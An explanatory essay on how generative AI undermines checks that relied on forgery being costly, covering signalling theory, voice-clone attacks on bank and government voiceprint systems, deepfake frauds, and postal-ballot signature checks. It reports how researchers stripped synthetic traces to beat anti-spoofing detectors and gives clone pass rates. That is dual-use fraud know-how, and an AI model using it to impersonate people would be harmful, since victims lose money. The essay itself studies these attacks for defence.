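# Institutions that relied on forgery being expensive, and what generative AI does to them

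## How a check can rest on the cost of faking

Institutions often have to decide whether something is genuine when they cannot find out directly. A bank gets a call from someone who wants to move money, a court receives a recording, and a university receives an essay. Each usually checks the item itself, such as whether the voice sounds like the customer's or whether the essay reads like the work of someone who followed the course. These checks long worked well enough, largely because a convincing fake took skill, time or money. Generative AI, which produces text, speech, images or video on request, has removed much of the need for all three.

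Recognising a familiar voice on the telephone is an everyday check of this kind. A man gets a call from his daughter, who has lost her wallet and needs $500, and he sends the money because he knows her voice. A skilled mimic with some recordings and a few weeks of practice might have been able to imitate her, but the father was safe because that was too much work for $500, and people with the talent had better uses for it.

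Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played 304 listeners pairs of short clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When the clips came from two people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same person" for about 11% of the pairs. When one clip was real and the other was a clone, new speech that software generated from recordings of that person's voice, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. The cloning service cost as little as $5 a month. These listeners did not know the speakers, so a father might do better. Still, a stranger with a similar voice, who would usually fail this check, could usually pass it by paying $5 for a clone.

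Forgery cost is the money, time, skill and risk it takes to produce a fake that passes a given check. It depends on the check, because a fake signature that gets past a clerk who glances at it can still fail when an examiner looks at it under a microscope.

Two kinds of check depend in different ways on forgery being difficult. A likeness check accepts something, such as a voice, signature or video recording, because it looks or sounds like a particular person or a real event. People take an effort signal, such as a tailored cover letter or a long personal letter to a member of parliament, as evidence of ability, sincerity or work because it was laborious to produce. Only a faker has to work to pass a likeness check, since a daughter phoning her parents does nothing special to sound like herself. With an effort signal, the genuine sender has to work too, and the receiver wants to see that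 work. An effort signal can therefore fail without anyone lying. An honest applicant who lets software write the cover letter has forged nothing, but the letter no longer shows that the applicant took trouble over it.

### Spence's model of signalling

The standard account of why costly signals carry information comes from the economist Michael Spence. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he considered an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant is and must judge by what the applicant presents. Spence used the term "indices" for traits the applicant cannot control, such as age, and "signals" for those the applicant can acquire at a cost, such as education.

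In Spence's numerical example, a Group I worker is worth 1 to the employer and a Group II worker is worth 2. Education adds nothing to anyone's productivity. An amount y of education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, counting time and strain as well as fees. The employer starts by guessing that anyone with at least some level y* of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and offers wages to match.

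Education short of y* costs a worker something without raising pay, and education beyond y* raises pay no further, so the only sensible choices are zero and exactly y*. A Group I worker nets 1 with no education and 2 − y* by studying, and so chooses zero whenever y* is greater than 1. A Group II worker nets 2 − y*/2 by studying, which beats 1 whenever y* is less than 2. For any requirement between 1 and 2, Group II studies and Group I does not. The employer hires on that basis, sees how the new workers turn out, and finds the original guess confirmed. Spence called such a self-confirming arrangement a signalling equilibrium, and the signal here is separating because only Group II finds it worth sending.

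Spence also described pooling arrangements, in which both kinds of sender look alike. Suppose half the workers are in each group, and the employer pays the average value, 1.5, to anyone with an education of 0.4 and only 1 to anyone without it. After the cost of studying, a Group I worker keeps 1.1 and a Group II worker keeps 1.3, so both study. The requirement can persist for years, even though everyone bears the cost of meeting it and the employer learns nothing from it.

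A signal can distinguish between groups only if it costs them different amounts. Spence called this the critical assumption: unless the signal costs capable workers less than incapable ones, everyone invests in it in the same way and nobody can tell them apart. The psychologist Tom Stafford wrote in *When trusted signals collapse* that a signal must cost fakers more than it costs honest people if it is to last, a rule that biologists also use to explain why animals' displays can be reliable. He was discussing Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where proposals stopped indicating ability once AI could write them.

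Suppose acceptance is worth 100 to any sender, and producing what the check demands costs a genuine sender 20 and a faker 120. The genuine sender comes out 80 ahead. The faker would lose 20 and so doesn't send, which means the receiver can accept whatever arrives. If the faker's cost falls to 1, the faker gains 99, more than the genuine sender, and everyone sends. If 30 of every 100 would-be senders are fakers, 30 of every 100 items are then fake, and nothing in an item shows which kind it is. The receiver has only the base rate to go on, which is the share of fakes among everything that arrives before anyone applies a check.

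In this example, the base rate has risen from zero to 30%, although people are no more dishonest than before. This makes the check's old record easy to misread. An office that saw hardly any fakes for twenty years may conclude that its staff are good at spotting them, when very few people were sending any.

Spence's distinction between indices and signals also helps explain likeness checks, even though the model is about studying. Spence observed in a footnote that some traits count as fixed only because changing them costs more than it could bring in. A borrower could buy a house to impress a lender, but the gain from a better loan would never cover the cost, so the lender can treat home ownership as almost fixed. Voices and faces used to belong in that category. It was always possible to acquire another person's voice, but doing so cost far more than it could bring in. Cheap cloning now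 lets anyone buy one.

In practice costs may fall only part of the way, and receivers may respond by asking for more. In Spence's algebra, if each unit of the signal costs a faker a and a genuine sender b, the requirement has to lie between 1/a and 1/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, that range is again 1 to 2. If the faker's cost per unit drops to 0.6, the requirement must rise above 1.67 to keep fakers out, which raises the genuine sender's minimum total cost from just over 0.5 to just over 0.83. If it drops to 0.5, no requirement works. But if AI halves the cost per unit for both, the employer can double the requirement and leave everyone's total cost unchanged, so the harm comes from the faker's cost falling relative to the genuine sender's.

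Vaccari (2026) models that narrowing in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*. Applicants can buy AI help with a written application, and the help saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones. The employer sees the application but not how it was produced. Sometimes everyone submits the same application. Sometimes only some of the weaker applicants submit the same application as the stronger ones (partial pooling), and the rest reveal themselves by submitting a basic one. In other cases the stronger applicants still stand out, and the employer learns exactly as much as before AI. But to stand out, those applicants have to produce something more elaborate than before, and the extra effort can outweigh everything the AI saved.

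Vaccari also gives the employer a "hard signal", evidence that AI cannot easily substitute for, such as a supervised work trial. Enough of this evidence ends full pooling, though partial pooling can survive, and an employer can supervise only a limited number of trials. These theorems about a stylised market show which outcomes are possible, but how often each one occurs has to be measured.

### The forger's condition

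Nobody in Spence's model goes to prison for getting a degree. Forgers run that risk, and it belongs in the calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. For a forger who cares about money and has nothing better to do, an attempt is worthwhile when

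pG − c − qF > 0

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G the gain if it does, c the cost of making and delivering the attempt, q the chance of punishment and F the size of the penalty. The condition splits forgery cost in two, with money, time and skill in c and risk in qF.

Take a fraud that works one time in a hundred and brings in $5,000 when it works, so that pG is $50.

| Cost per attempt (c) | Chance of punishment (q) | Penalty (F) | Expected profit per attempt |
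|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | none | none | −$150 |
| $1 | none | none | +$49 |
| $1 | 0.5% | $20,000 | −$51 |

If each attempt at fraud costs $200, no sensible person tries, even with no police. If it costs $1, the fraud is profitable, but a one-in-200 chance of a $20,000 penalty adds an expected cost of $100 and makes it unprofitable again. Punishment can therefore deter fraud when the cost of faking no longer does, but with these figures it fails once the chance of punishment drops below about 0.25%, or one attempt in 400.

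The timing of the penalty also matters. If the first detection stops the forger, it comes after 200 attempts on average, by which point the forger has made about $9,800, and a $20,000 penalty turns that into a loss. If the authorities act only after 10,000 attempts, the forger has made $490,000 and still has $470,000 after paying the same penalty.

In one real case, c was extremely small and F was large. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in the United States received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the audio earned $150 for it. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, was later fined $6 million, and the telecommunications company that carried them was fined $1 million. The fines came too late to help this election, but anyone planning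 a similar campaign now has to take F into account.

How much that matters depends on the chance of getting caught. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than a change in the punishment does. The outlook for catching forgers is poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many tools for making fake content as free or cheap, usable without technical expertise and available anonymously, and it lists the difficulty of tracing content to its maker among the main problems for governments. The same technology can therefore lower both the cost of faking, c, and the chance of getting caught, q.

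### One good fake and ten thousand

A check may depend only on the cost of making one good fake, or only on the cost of making the ten-thousandth. When a single success is worth a fortune, forgers will pay for quality. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts how fraudsters in January 2024 used AI-generated participants in a video conference to obtain $25 million in transfers from the engineering firm Arup. A one-in-a-hundred chance at that sum would justify spending up to $250,000. High prices alone would not have protected such a transfer, so its protection depended on hardly anyone being able to produce a live video impersonation at any price.

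Other channels are worth attacking only in bulk. One fake letter to a legislator achieves little, so the forger needs thousands. Printing thousands of copies of one letter was always cheap, but the copies were identical, so an office could group them together. To make the letters different, someone had to write each one separately. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes fluent prose on request, can vary each letter for next to nothing.

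The cost of checking does not fall as far as the cost of faking. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, put the cost of one false article from the cheapest models tested at about a tenth of a cent. Checking the article with an AI fact-checking agent cost more than 20 cents. On average, about two thirds of that went on web searches, which a forger inventing an article doesn't need. At those rates, 10,000 articles cost about $10 to write and over $2,000 to check, so checking everything it receives can bankrupt an institution even if it catches every fake.

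But generation is only part of c. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, in discussing political manipulation, that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it. Telephone lines, postage and accounts that look real still cost money, and as writing becomes nearly free, they make up most of what a bulk forger pays.

### What generative AI made cheap

Each kind of tool removed a different piece of work. LLMs removed the labour of composing prose to suit a particular reader. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, people who had conversed with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. Voice cloning removed the need for a mimic. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning model that anyone can download and run in real time on a laptop or smartphone,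 so no company has to approve its use. Image generators took over work that once needed a specialist with editing software. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, a forger can increasingly describe the wanted document in plain language. Video generators can animate a face from a single photograph on consumer hardware, so people can make deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video presented as genuine) at home. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, reduce the other work around a fake, since they can research a target, buy things and correspond with third parties.

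Cheap attempts also improve the success rate. A forger used to get one try at a signature. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) observes that a forger can now keep generating until the result looks right for its audience. In the forger's condition, p rises while c falls.

A new method of forgery lowers the cost of faking only if it is cheaper than the cheapest existing one. Underground sellers already offered cheap false documents, and *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) found that they still appeared to work mainly from ready-made templates and ordinary image editing, with generative AI in a minor role.

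### Four questions about a failing check

People tend to credit a familiar check with proving more than it did. A voice on the telephone was evidence of who was speaking, but not of whether they were telling the truth. An essay showed that somebody had understood the material and spent some evenings on it, but teachers always had to take it partly on trust that the student had written it.

Making papers easier to produce can also either improve or worsen them, depending on which part of the work becomes easier. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models researchers who divide their time between the substance of a paper and its presentation. When polishing becomes easier, presentation becomes a more attractive use of time and substance suffers. When carrying out the research becomes easier, substance improves, but only up to a point, because having an original idea and interpreting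 it still take effort.

Some protections remain after the cost of faking has gone. They may be penalties, delivery charges, physical work, or cryptographic signatures, which depend on a secret key rather than on looking genuine. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on institutions that have more submissions than they can read, argues that AI changes submissions more slowly where each one depends on a clinical trial or fieldwork, and very fast where the whole job is writing, as with patent specifications and legal briefs. A cap on the number of submissions helps less than it seems to, because applicants with AI can put more into each one, which still increases the amount to read.

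Finally, the victim of a successful fraud is often not the only one who bears the loss. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that poorly checked AI output moves work from the person who sends it to the judges, teachers, reviewers and managers who have to correct or reject it. Genuine senders can also lose through false positives, when someone wrongly flags their work as fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgements of real and synthetic recordings from 1,768 people and compared them with the results of a 2021 experiment. Accuracy on the fakes had hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, even though newer software had produced them. Accuracy on genuine recordings had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, so listeners mistook more than a third of them for synthetic ones.

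## Voice checks at banks and over the phone

A bank that takes instructions by telephone has to distinguish its customers from strangers who know their account numbers. Banks used to rely mostly on questions about dates of birth, addresses and security numbers, until so much personal data had leaked that fraudsters could often answer them too. In KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login*, James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, gave this as the reason banks had to try something new. Recognising customers by voice was also quicker. Barclays told the consumer website MoneySavingExpert (2016) that voice recognition had cut security checks for wealthy clients from 90 seconds to 10.

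According to HSBC UK's own figures (2021), the bank's Voice ID system, which over 2.8 million customers were using, stopped almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. The bank had in mind callers who had stolen or guessed a customer's personal details, rather than callers with a copy of the customer's voice.

### How software recognises a caller

The customer first has to enrol. Callers to Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare payments service, say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*. The UK tax authority, HMRC, has callers repeat "my voice is my password" up to five times. Software then converts the recordings into a voiceprint, a numerical summary of the voice. HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* describes the voiceprint as a pattern drawn from the voice's sound and rhythm.

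In current research systems, a neural network trained on many speakers does the conversion. It turns any recording into a list of numbers (a vector), and training adjusts it until recordings of the same person give similar vectors and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. When someone later calls and claims to be the customer, the network turns the new speech into a second vector, and the system measures how close the two are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

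similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the bottom line is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With two numbers in each vector, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

The system accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold. Nobody sounds exactly the same on every call, so a customer's own scores vary, and a stranger with a similar voice will sometimes score well. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers (fewer false accepts) but turns away more customers (more false rejects). Where security matters most, institutions commonly choose a false accept rate of 0.01%, which lets in one stranger in 10,000.

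False rejects are a minor problem for customers, who can usually verify their identity another way. According to Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* page, staff can ask security questions if the voice check fails. But a fraudster who fails the voice check can try the questions too, unless the bank treats the failed match as a warning.

### Why a clone scores like the customer

The 0.01% figure is for strangers speaking in their own voices, so it doesn't measure how often the system would accept a copy of the customer's voice.

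King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, explains that the voice-cloning method now dominant in research imitates a new speaker from a short sample supplied when the software runs, without retraining. *LJ-Spoof* (2026) reports that open-source systems need a sample of 5 to 10 seconds.

A clone scores well because it reproduces the features that the verifier measures. According to King, researchers commonly grade cloning systems by running the synthetic speech through speaker-verification software and reporting its cosine similarity to the real speaker. Developers who improve their clones by this measure also make them better at passing voice checks, even if that is not their goal.

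King notes that verification software has long been better than people at telling speakers apart. This does not protect against voice cloning, because the software checks whose voice it is, and a good clone has the customer's voice. Checking whether a person is speaking at all requires a separate test.

### Tests on real accounts and in the laboratory

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI clone of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank, as he described in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. He recorded about five minutes of speech and used a free online service to make the clone. The bank's system rejected the clone several times before accepting it, and Cox also had to give his date of birth. He then had access to the account balance and a list of recent transactions.

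A Guardian Australia journalist similarly fooled Centrelink's voice recognition with AI that year, using four minutes of audio, according to Slashdot's *AI Fools Voice Recognition Used To Verify Identity By Australian Tax Office*. The journalist also needed the customer's reference number, which Centrelink prints on its letters.

In 2024, the BBC's Shari Vahl tested the voice checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax. An expert cloned her voice from a radio interview, and the clone passed both banks' checks. It worked through studio speakers and later through an ordinary iPad speaker at her kitchen table. Vahl was calling from her registered phone number, so a criminal would have needed to steal her phone and keep it unlocked, as she pointed out in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*.

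These tests prove that a clone could get through, but three journalists calling their own accounts cannot show how often one would. In 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo in Canada measured success rates against systems that also had countermeasures to detect synthetic speech. They identified traces that give computer-generated audio away and wrote a program to remove them. The university's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports a headline success rate of up to 99% within six tries, but only against some of the less sophisticated systems. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, a single four-second attack worked 10% of the time, and the rate rose to over 40% in less than thirty seconds. A system that allows several attempts can be much weaker than its single-attempt figure suggests, since six independent tries at 10%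 each would succeed at least once 47% of the time.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested newer cloning software in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then tested the clones against a verifier set to a false accept rate of 0.01%. Clones from the three systems passed 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the time. The abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the team tested a well-known research design that they had trained on public recordings, so a bank's own product might do better or worse.

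A similarity threshold high enough to stop most of the most successful voice clones would also turn away many real customers. Genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8 against each other, and those clones averaged 0.679.

### Detecting synthetic speech

The usual defence is to add anti-spoofing software, which judges whether the speech came from a person or a machine. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current systems either merge this software's score with the voice-match score or run the two checks one after the other.

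Hong and colleagues also tested a leading detector. They reported its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. The rate was 0.83% on clones from the three systems represented in its training data and 24.84% on speech from eight other generators, though the second test used only 326 clips.

Even the good result is less reassuring once you account for the base rate. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, and ten of them use cloned voices.

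| Source of the clones | Equal error rate | Clones caught, out of 10 | Genuine callers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators the detector trained on | 0.83% | about 10 | about 830 |
| Eight other generators | 24.84% | 7 or 8 | about 24,800 |

In the first row, a flagged caller is still about 80 times more likely to be a customer than a clone. A bank may be able to tolerate this if flagged callers only have to answer a few security questions. A bank could not accept the results in the second row. It would have to make the detector less sensitive, which would let more than a quarter of the clones through.

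Other difficulties proved easier to fix. Background noise raised the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training on artificially degraded recordings cut it to 2.55%. The detector was trained on Mandarin but also worked fairly well on English, with error rates of 3.48% and 4.59% on two standard test sets. Engineers can train a detector on noisy recordings and other languages, but not on speech from a generator that hasn't come out yet.

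This weakness is more than a decade old. King describes the first ASVspoof contest in 2015, where 16 teams competed to detect synthetic speech. Their detectors were nearly perfect on the kinds of fake they had been trained on and very poor on one kind they had not been trained on. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) reports that leading detectors still perform significantly worse with new generators or recording conditions.

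### "Fully defeated", or one layer among several

On 22 July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint. Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025) quotes him calling it crazy that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints as authentication. The American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal* (2024) had already described voice as gaining a reputation as one of the most vulnerable biometrics.

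The banks say they don't depend on the voice alone. Santander told the BBC that voice ID was one element of its security, that further checks depended on what the customer asked for, and that it had seen no fraud as a result of voice ID. Lloyds and Halifax described a "layered approach" and said voice ID was more secure than asking customers for things they know. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Adam Gill of Stearns Bank likewise argued for keeping biometrics and combining them with other factors, such as something the customer has. In a 2025 survey reported in the same article, a third of 125 executives in banking, credit unions and payments said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes.

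Both sides could be right, because Altman was talking about the voiceprint alone and the banks were talking about the other checks used with it. How much those checks help depends on whether a fraudster with a cloned voice can pass them too. If a clone passes the voice check 56% of the time and an independent second check stops 99 attackers in 100, about 0.6% get through both. If the second check is a date of birth that the fraudster already has, the figure stays at 56%.

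In the journalists' tests, the other checks were a date of birth, a reference number printed on letters and a registered phone. Only the phone would have been a serious obstacle. All three institutions in Britain let the caller reach account information, even if moving money would have required more. That information is useful to a criminal. Vahl describes a woman who believed a caller was from her bank because he knew about transactions on her account.

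The comparison with security questions is harder to judge. Voice ID may well have stopped more fraud than it allowed, because a criminal can buy thousands of people's details at once but needs a recording of each victim to clone their voice. The banks have published no figures that would settle the question. Their reports of seeing no cloning fraud are some evidence, since customers complain when money disappears, but a successful clone would appear in the bank's records as an ordinary match.

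### Who still uses voice identification

Several large institutions have kept voice identification, and HMRC has expanded it. HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) sets out a plan to introduce enrolment on five more groups of calls between July and November 2025, starting with income tax deducted from wages and ending with National Insurance. Callers who enrol no longer answer security questions at the start of a call, so the voice check replaces another check and is hard to describe as an extra layer.

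Centrelink, whose system the Guardian journalist beat in 2023, still offered voiceprints in November 2026. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, tells customers that the system can recognise an impostor or a recording. The Australian Taxation Office was also still enrolling callers, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026). Lloyds still offers Voice ID, and HSBC tells customers on its *Voice ID* page for the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice".

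HMRC made a similar promise in its February 2025 privacy notice, which told callers that voiceprints "cannot be replicated or stolen". The stored voiceprint may be hard to misuse, since HMRC keeps it in a proprietary format and separately from the caller's reference details. But a fraudster can clone a person's voice without that file, using recorded speech from a source such as a radio broadcast or online video.

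One reason to keep voice identification is that it saves time. Biometric Update's *Australian tax office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics* reported in 2018 that voiceprints had cut the average enquiry by 48 seconds and that the office had used them in 4.8 million interactions. If each interaction was 48 seconds shorter, the office saved 64,000 hours. An institution that drops voice identification has to spend that time again or move its callers to another check, such as confirming the call in an app.

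### When a person does the recognising

Most people who act on a phone call have no software to help them tell whether the voice is real. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, the listeners fooled by voice clones had never met the speakers. But a fraud at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, suggests that knowing the speaker may not be enough protection.

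In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for urgent transfers for an international deal, saying technical problems prevented Intesa from making them itself. A man who sounded like the head of a large law firm's Italian office then phoned to confirm the deal. Molesini knew that lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). Emails followed with the account details, and Molesini told the finance director to make the transfers.

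The fraudsters obtained €95 million. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Fideuram soon noticed irregularities, alerted other banks and recovered more than half of the money, but that about €36 million was still missing in September (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026). They also said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

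The 2024 video-call fraud against Arup in Hong Kong worked in a similar way. According to Il Post, which doesn't name the company and calls it a financial institution, an employee received a message about a confidential transaction and was suspicious. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference, where a deepfake of the chief financial officer confirmed the request. Seeing and hearing a familiar colleague removed the employee's doubt.

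In both frauds, the victim received a message through one channel and what looked like independent confirmation from a familiar person through another. Because the fraudsters had opened every channel, the second contact added no evidence beyond that person's likeness.

Smaller frauds use the same method. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who got a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance and said that a relative was in hospital. He sent 95,990 rupees in less than an hour. In the UK, National Trading Standards found criminals cloning the victims' own voices. Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for* describes how a caller conducts a fake "lifestyle survey" to collect personal and financial details, and the criminals later use the cloned voice to set up direct debits in phone calls that the victim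 need not hear.

### How much of the loss involves cloning

Official fraud figures are of little use for measuring voice cloning. India recorded 2.8 million complaints of cyber fraud in 2025, with losses of about 225 billion rupees, but Seth notes that the government has no separate figure for voice cloning. In the United States, the FBI added a section on AI fraud to its annual Internet Crime Report in 2026, according to U.S. Bank. AI fraud can also cover written messages and fake images, so even a total for that category would not isolate cloned calls.

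Private estimates don't fill the gap. American Banker cites a forecast by Deloitte, a consulting firm, that US fraud losses involving generative AI will rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, but this covers every use of the technology, not just voice cloning. In a survey of 3,010 UK adults for Starling Bank's *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024), 28% said they had been the target of a voice-cloning scam in the past year. That figure rests on people's own impressions, and 46% of the sample had never heard of such scams.

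Victims can rarely tell how a caller produced the voice. Frauds in which a stranger pretends to be a relative are older than cloning, and a bad line and a frightening story can make the stranger much more convincing. In the Kolkata call, the victim recognised the voice, but Seth's account doesn't mention anyone examining a recording. The published totals don't show whether cloning is behind a large or small share of impersonation fraud.

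### Calling back and agreed phrases

Seth's main advice is to hang up and call the person back on a number already saved in the phone. This works because it doesn't rely on the voice. A fraudster who can sound like a daughter would also have to answer her phone, which makes the fraud harder. The number has to come from somewhere other than the suspicious call or message, or the fraudster may answer it.

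People can check callers who claim to be from an institution in the same way. Customers of many British banks can dial 159 to reach their bank, as The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* explains. In April 2026 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) added a feature to its app that confirms whether a caller is from the office. Taxpayers don't have to recognise the caller to use it, but the ATO was still identifying taxpayers by voice when it added the feature.

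A call-back takes a few minutes and can be awkward, and it fails if the real person doesn't pick up. Fraudsters exploit this by making the request urgent. For a company, the main drawback is delay, because the rule has to apply to genuine deals too. It also has to apply to senior people, who may not like being checked.

The call also has to reach the person who supposedly made the original request. At Fideuram, the finance director could have called back the chairman, Molesini, and received a sincere confirmation, because Molesini really had given the order. Only a call to Messina, or to the lawyer on a number the bank already had, would have exposed the fraud.

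The alternative is a safe phrase that a family or office agrees on in advance. With "my voice is my password", everyone says the same words and the voice is supposed to be the secret, whereas a safe phrase relies only on the words. Starling Bank, which launched a campaign for safe phrases, says that agreeing on one takes a few minutes and that people should never share it digitally.

Safe phrases are quicker to use than a call-back and still work when the caller has lost their phone. They depend on people remembering the words and being willing to ask for them when someone they love seems to be in trouble. In Starling's survey, 8% said they would send whatever money the caller needed even if the call seemed strange. A phrase can also leak, as The Independent warns, and everyone who uses it then has to agree on a new one. That is easy enough for a family of four, but an office would have to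 do it whenever someone who knew the phrase left.

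## Signatures, identity documents and receipts

People often speak without committing themselves to anything, but they usually sign their names on purpose. When a bank receives a signed cheque, it takes the signature as evidence that its customer wrote the cheque, agreed to the payment and knew that signing would commit them to it. These inferences all depend on the customer having signed the cheque.

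Copying a signature never took much skill. Anyone with a signed letter could trace the signature against a window, and later anyone with a scanner could paste it into a document. Banks keep specimen signatures to compare with cheques, but checking every cheque by eye is slow, so staff tend to look mainly at large or unusual payments. Comparing signatures also doesn't catch a thief who steals a signed cheque from the post and changes only the payee's name and the amount.

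### Comparing signatures on postal ballots

Election offices publish far more about their signature checks than banks do. In 31 US states, election workers must compare the signature on a postal ballot's return documents with one on record for that voter, according to Ballotpedia's *How do election workers match signatures?* They look at features such as the slant of the letters. In some counties, software approves the clearest matches and people check the rest. If a signature doesn't seem to match, the office can often contact the voter, who has until a deadline to confirm the ballot is theirs. Officials call this "curing" the ballot.

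Voters cast almost 48 million postal ballots in the 2024 general election, and officials rejected 1.2% of them. Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2024* attributes 40.7% of those rejections to signatures that didn't match, or about 238,000 ballots, one in 200 of those cast. The US Election Assistance Commission's survey report, EAC (2025), found that more than 585,000 ballots entered the cure process, which lets voters fix problems with their ballots, and that over half of these were eventually counted.

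These are not quite error rates, because nobody knows how many of the rejected signatures were forged. Cured ballots give the best indication of how many were genuine, since a voter has vouched for each one. The University of Washington's *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (2026) reports that officials in the state challenged 1.6% of nearly 24 million ballots between 2020 and 2024 over a missing or non-matching signature, and that voters resolved about three in five of the challenges. That is roughly 230,000 genuine ballots. The other 150,000 or so could include forgeries, but also ballots from people who had moved, missed the letter or not bothered to reply.

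State auditors who reviewed Washington's 2020 ballots agreed with 98.7% of the counties' decisions, according to American Democracy Minute's *Washington State 2022 Audit of Rejected Mail Ballots Offers Valuable Insights* (2025). This shows that trained people usually judge the same pair of signatures the same way, though they can both be wrong about a voter whose signature has changed. The auditors found higher rejection rates among voters aged 18 to 21 (2.6%) and Black voters (2.5%), and ballots from non-native English speakers were 47% more likely to be rejected.

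The signature on file may also be a poor sample. Votebeat (2024) describes a case in Arizona where officials rejected a man's ballot after comparing the signature on the envelope with an electronic scribble. He found out weeks later. Fortune (2024) reported that six voters in a close county race in Hawaii declared that nothing was wrong with the signatures officials had called deficient. The state's Supreme Court still upheld the result and said the voters had received reasonable notice.

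Stricter signature comparison turns away more genuine voters, as a higher threshold does in a voice check. Maricopa County in Arizona rejected 7,220 ballots for bad signatures in 2024, or 396 in every 100,000, and the rate rose in 2025. Votebeat (2025) reports that the chairman of the county board asked the official in charge whether rejecting more signatures would increase trust in elections. The official replied that he was trying to build trust through bipartisan verification and multiple security checks. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many extra forgeries were caught, which would help to settle the argument.

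### What synthetic handwriting can do

Researchers often build handwriting generators to produce training data for software that reads handwriting or identifies its writer. They can test a generator by checking whether writer-identification software attributes its output to the person being imitated. *Generating Synthetic Data with Diffusion Models for Writer Identification* (2026) cites earlier work in which the software did so about 70% of the time for diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, and less than 5% of the time for an older kind of generator.

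Other results are much less impressive. In *InkShield*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that identification software ranked the imitated writer first for only 11.94% of generated samples, and in its top five for 36.52%. This result and the earlier one come from different experiments, so they don't show that the technology has got worse. Together they show that a good imitation is possible but far from guaranteed. *InkShield* tests a defence that slightly alters the edges of the ink strokes before someone puts a handwriting sample online. The defence cut the 11.94% figure to 2.03%, but it can't protect samples that are already public.

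Legibility is a problem too. *HandwritingAgent* (2026) compared seven systems on whole lines of text, and its own came closest to the original writers' style. But text-recognition software still made about 36 errors per 100 characters when reading that system's output (a character error rate of 0.36).

These experiments used ordinary handwriting rather than signatures, and none of them tried to fool a bank or an election office. A forger who needs one signature and has a real one to scan gains little from a generator. It would be more useful for producing many signatures by the same person, because nobody signs exactly the same way twice and identical copies look suspicious. It could also mass-produce handwritten letters to people who take handwriting as a sign of effort.

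### Forging a ballot takes more than a signature

A perfect signature isn't enough to cast a forged postal vote. The forger must also have the ballot paper and envelope that the election office issued to a particular voter, either by intercepting them or by requesting them with that voter's details. The forger then needs a sample of the voter's signature to copy, and has to return the ballot by post or through a drop box. If the real voter later tries to vote, the office discovers that someone has already voted in their name. AI can help with finding personal details and filling in forms, but it can't physically intercept ballots, and each forged ballot is a separate offence.

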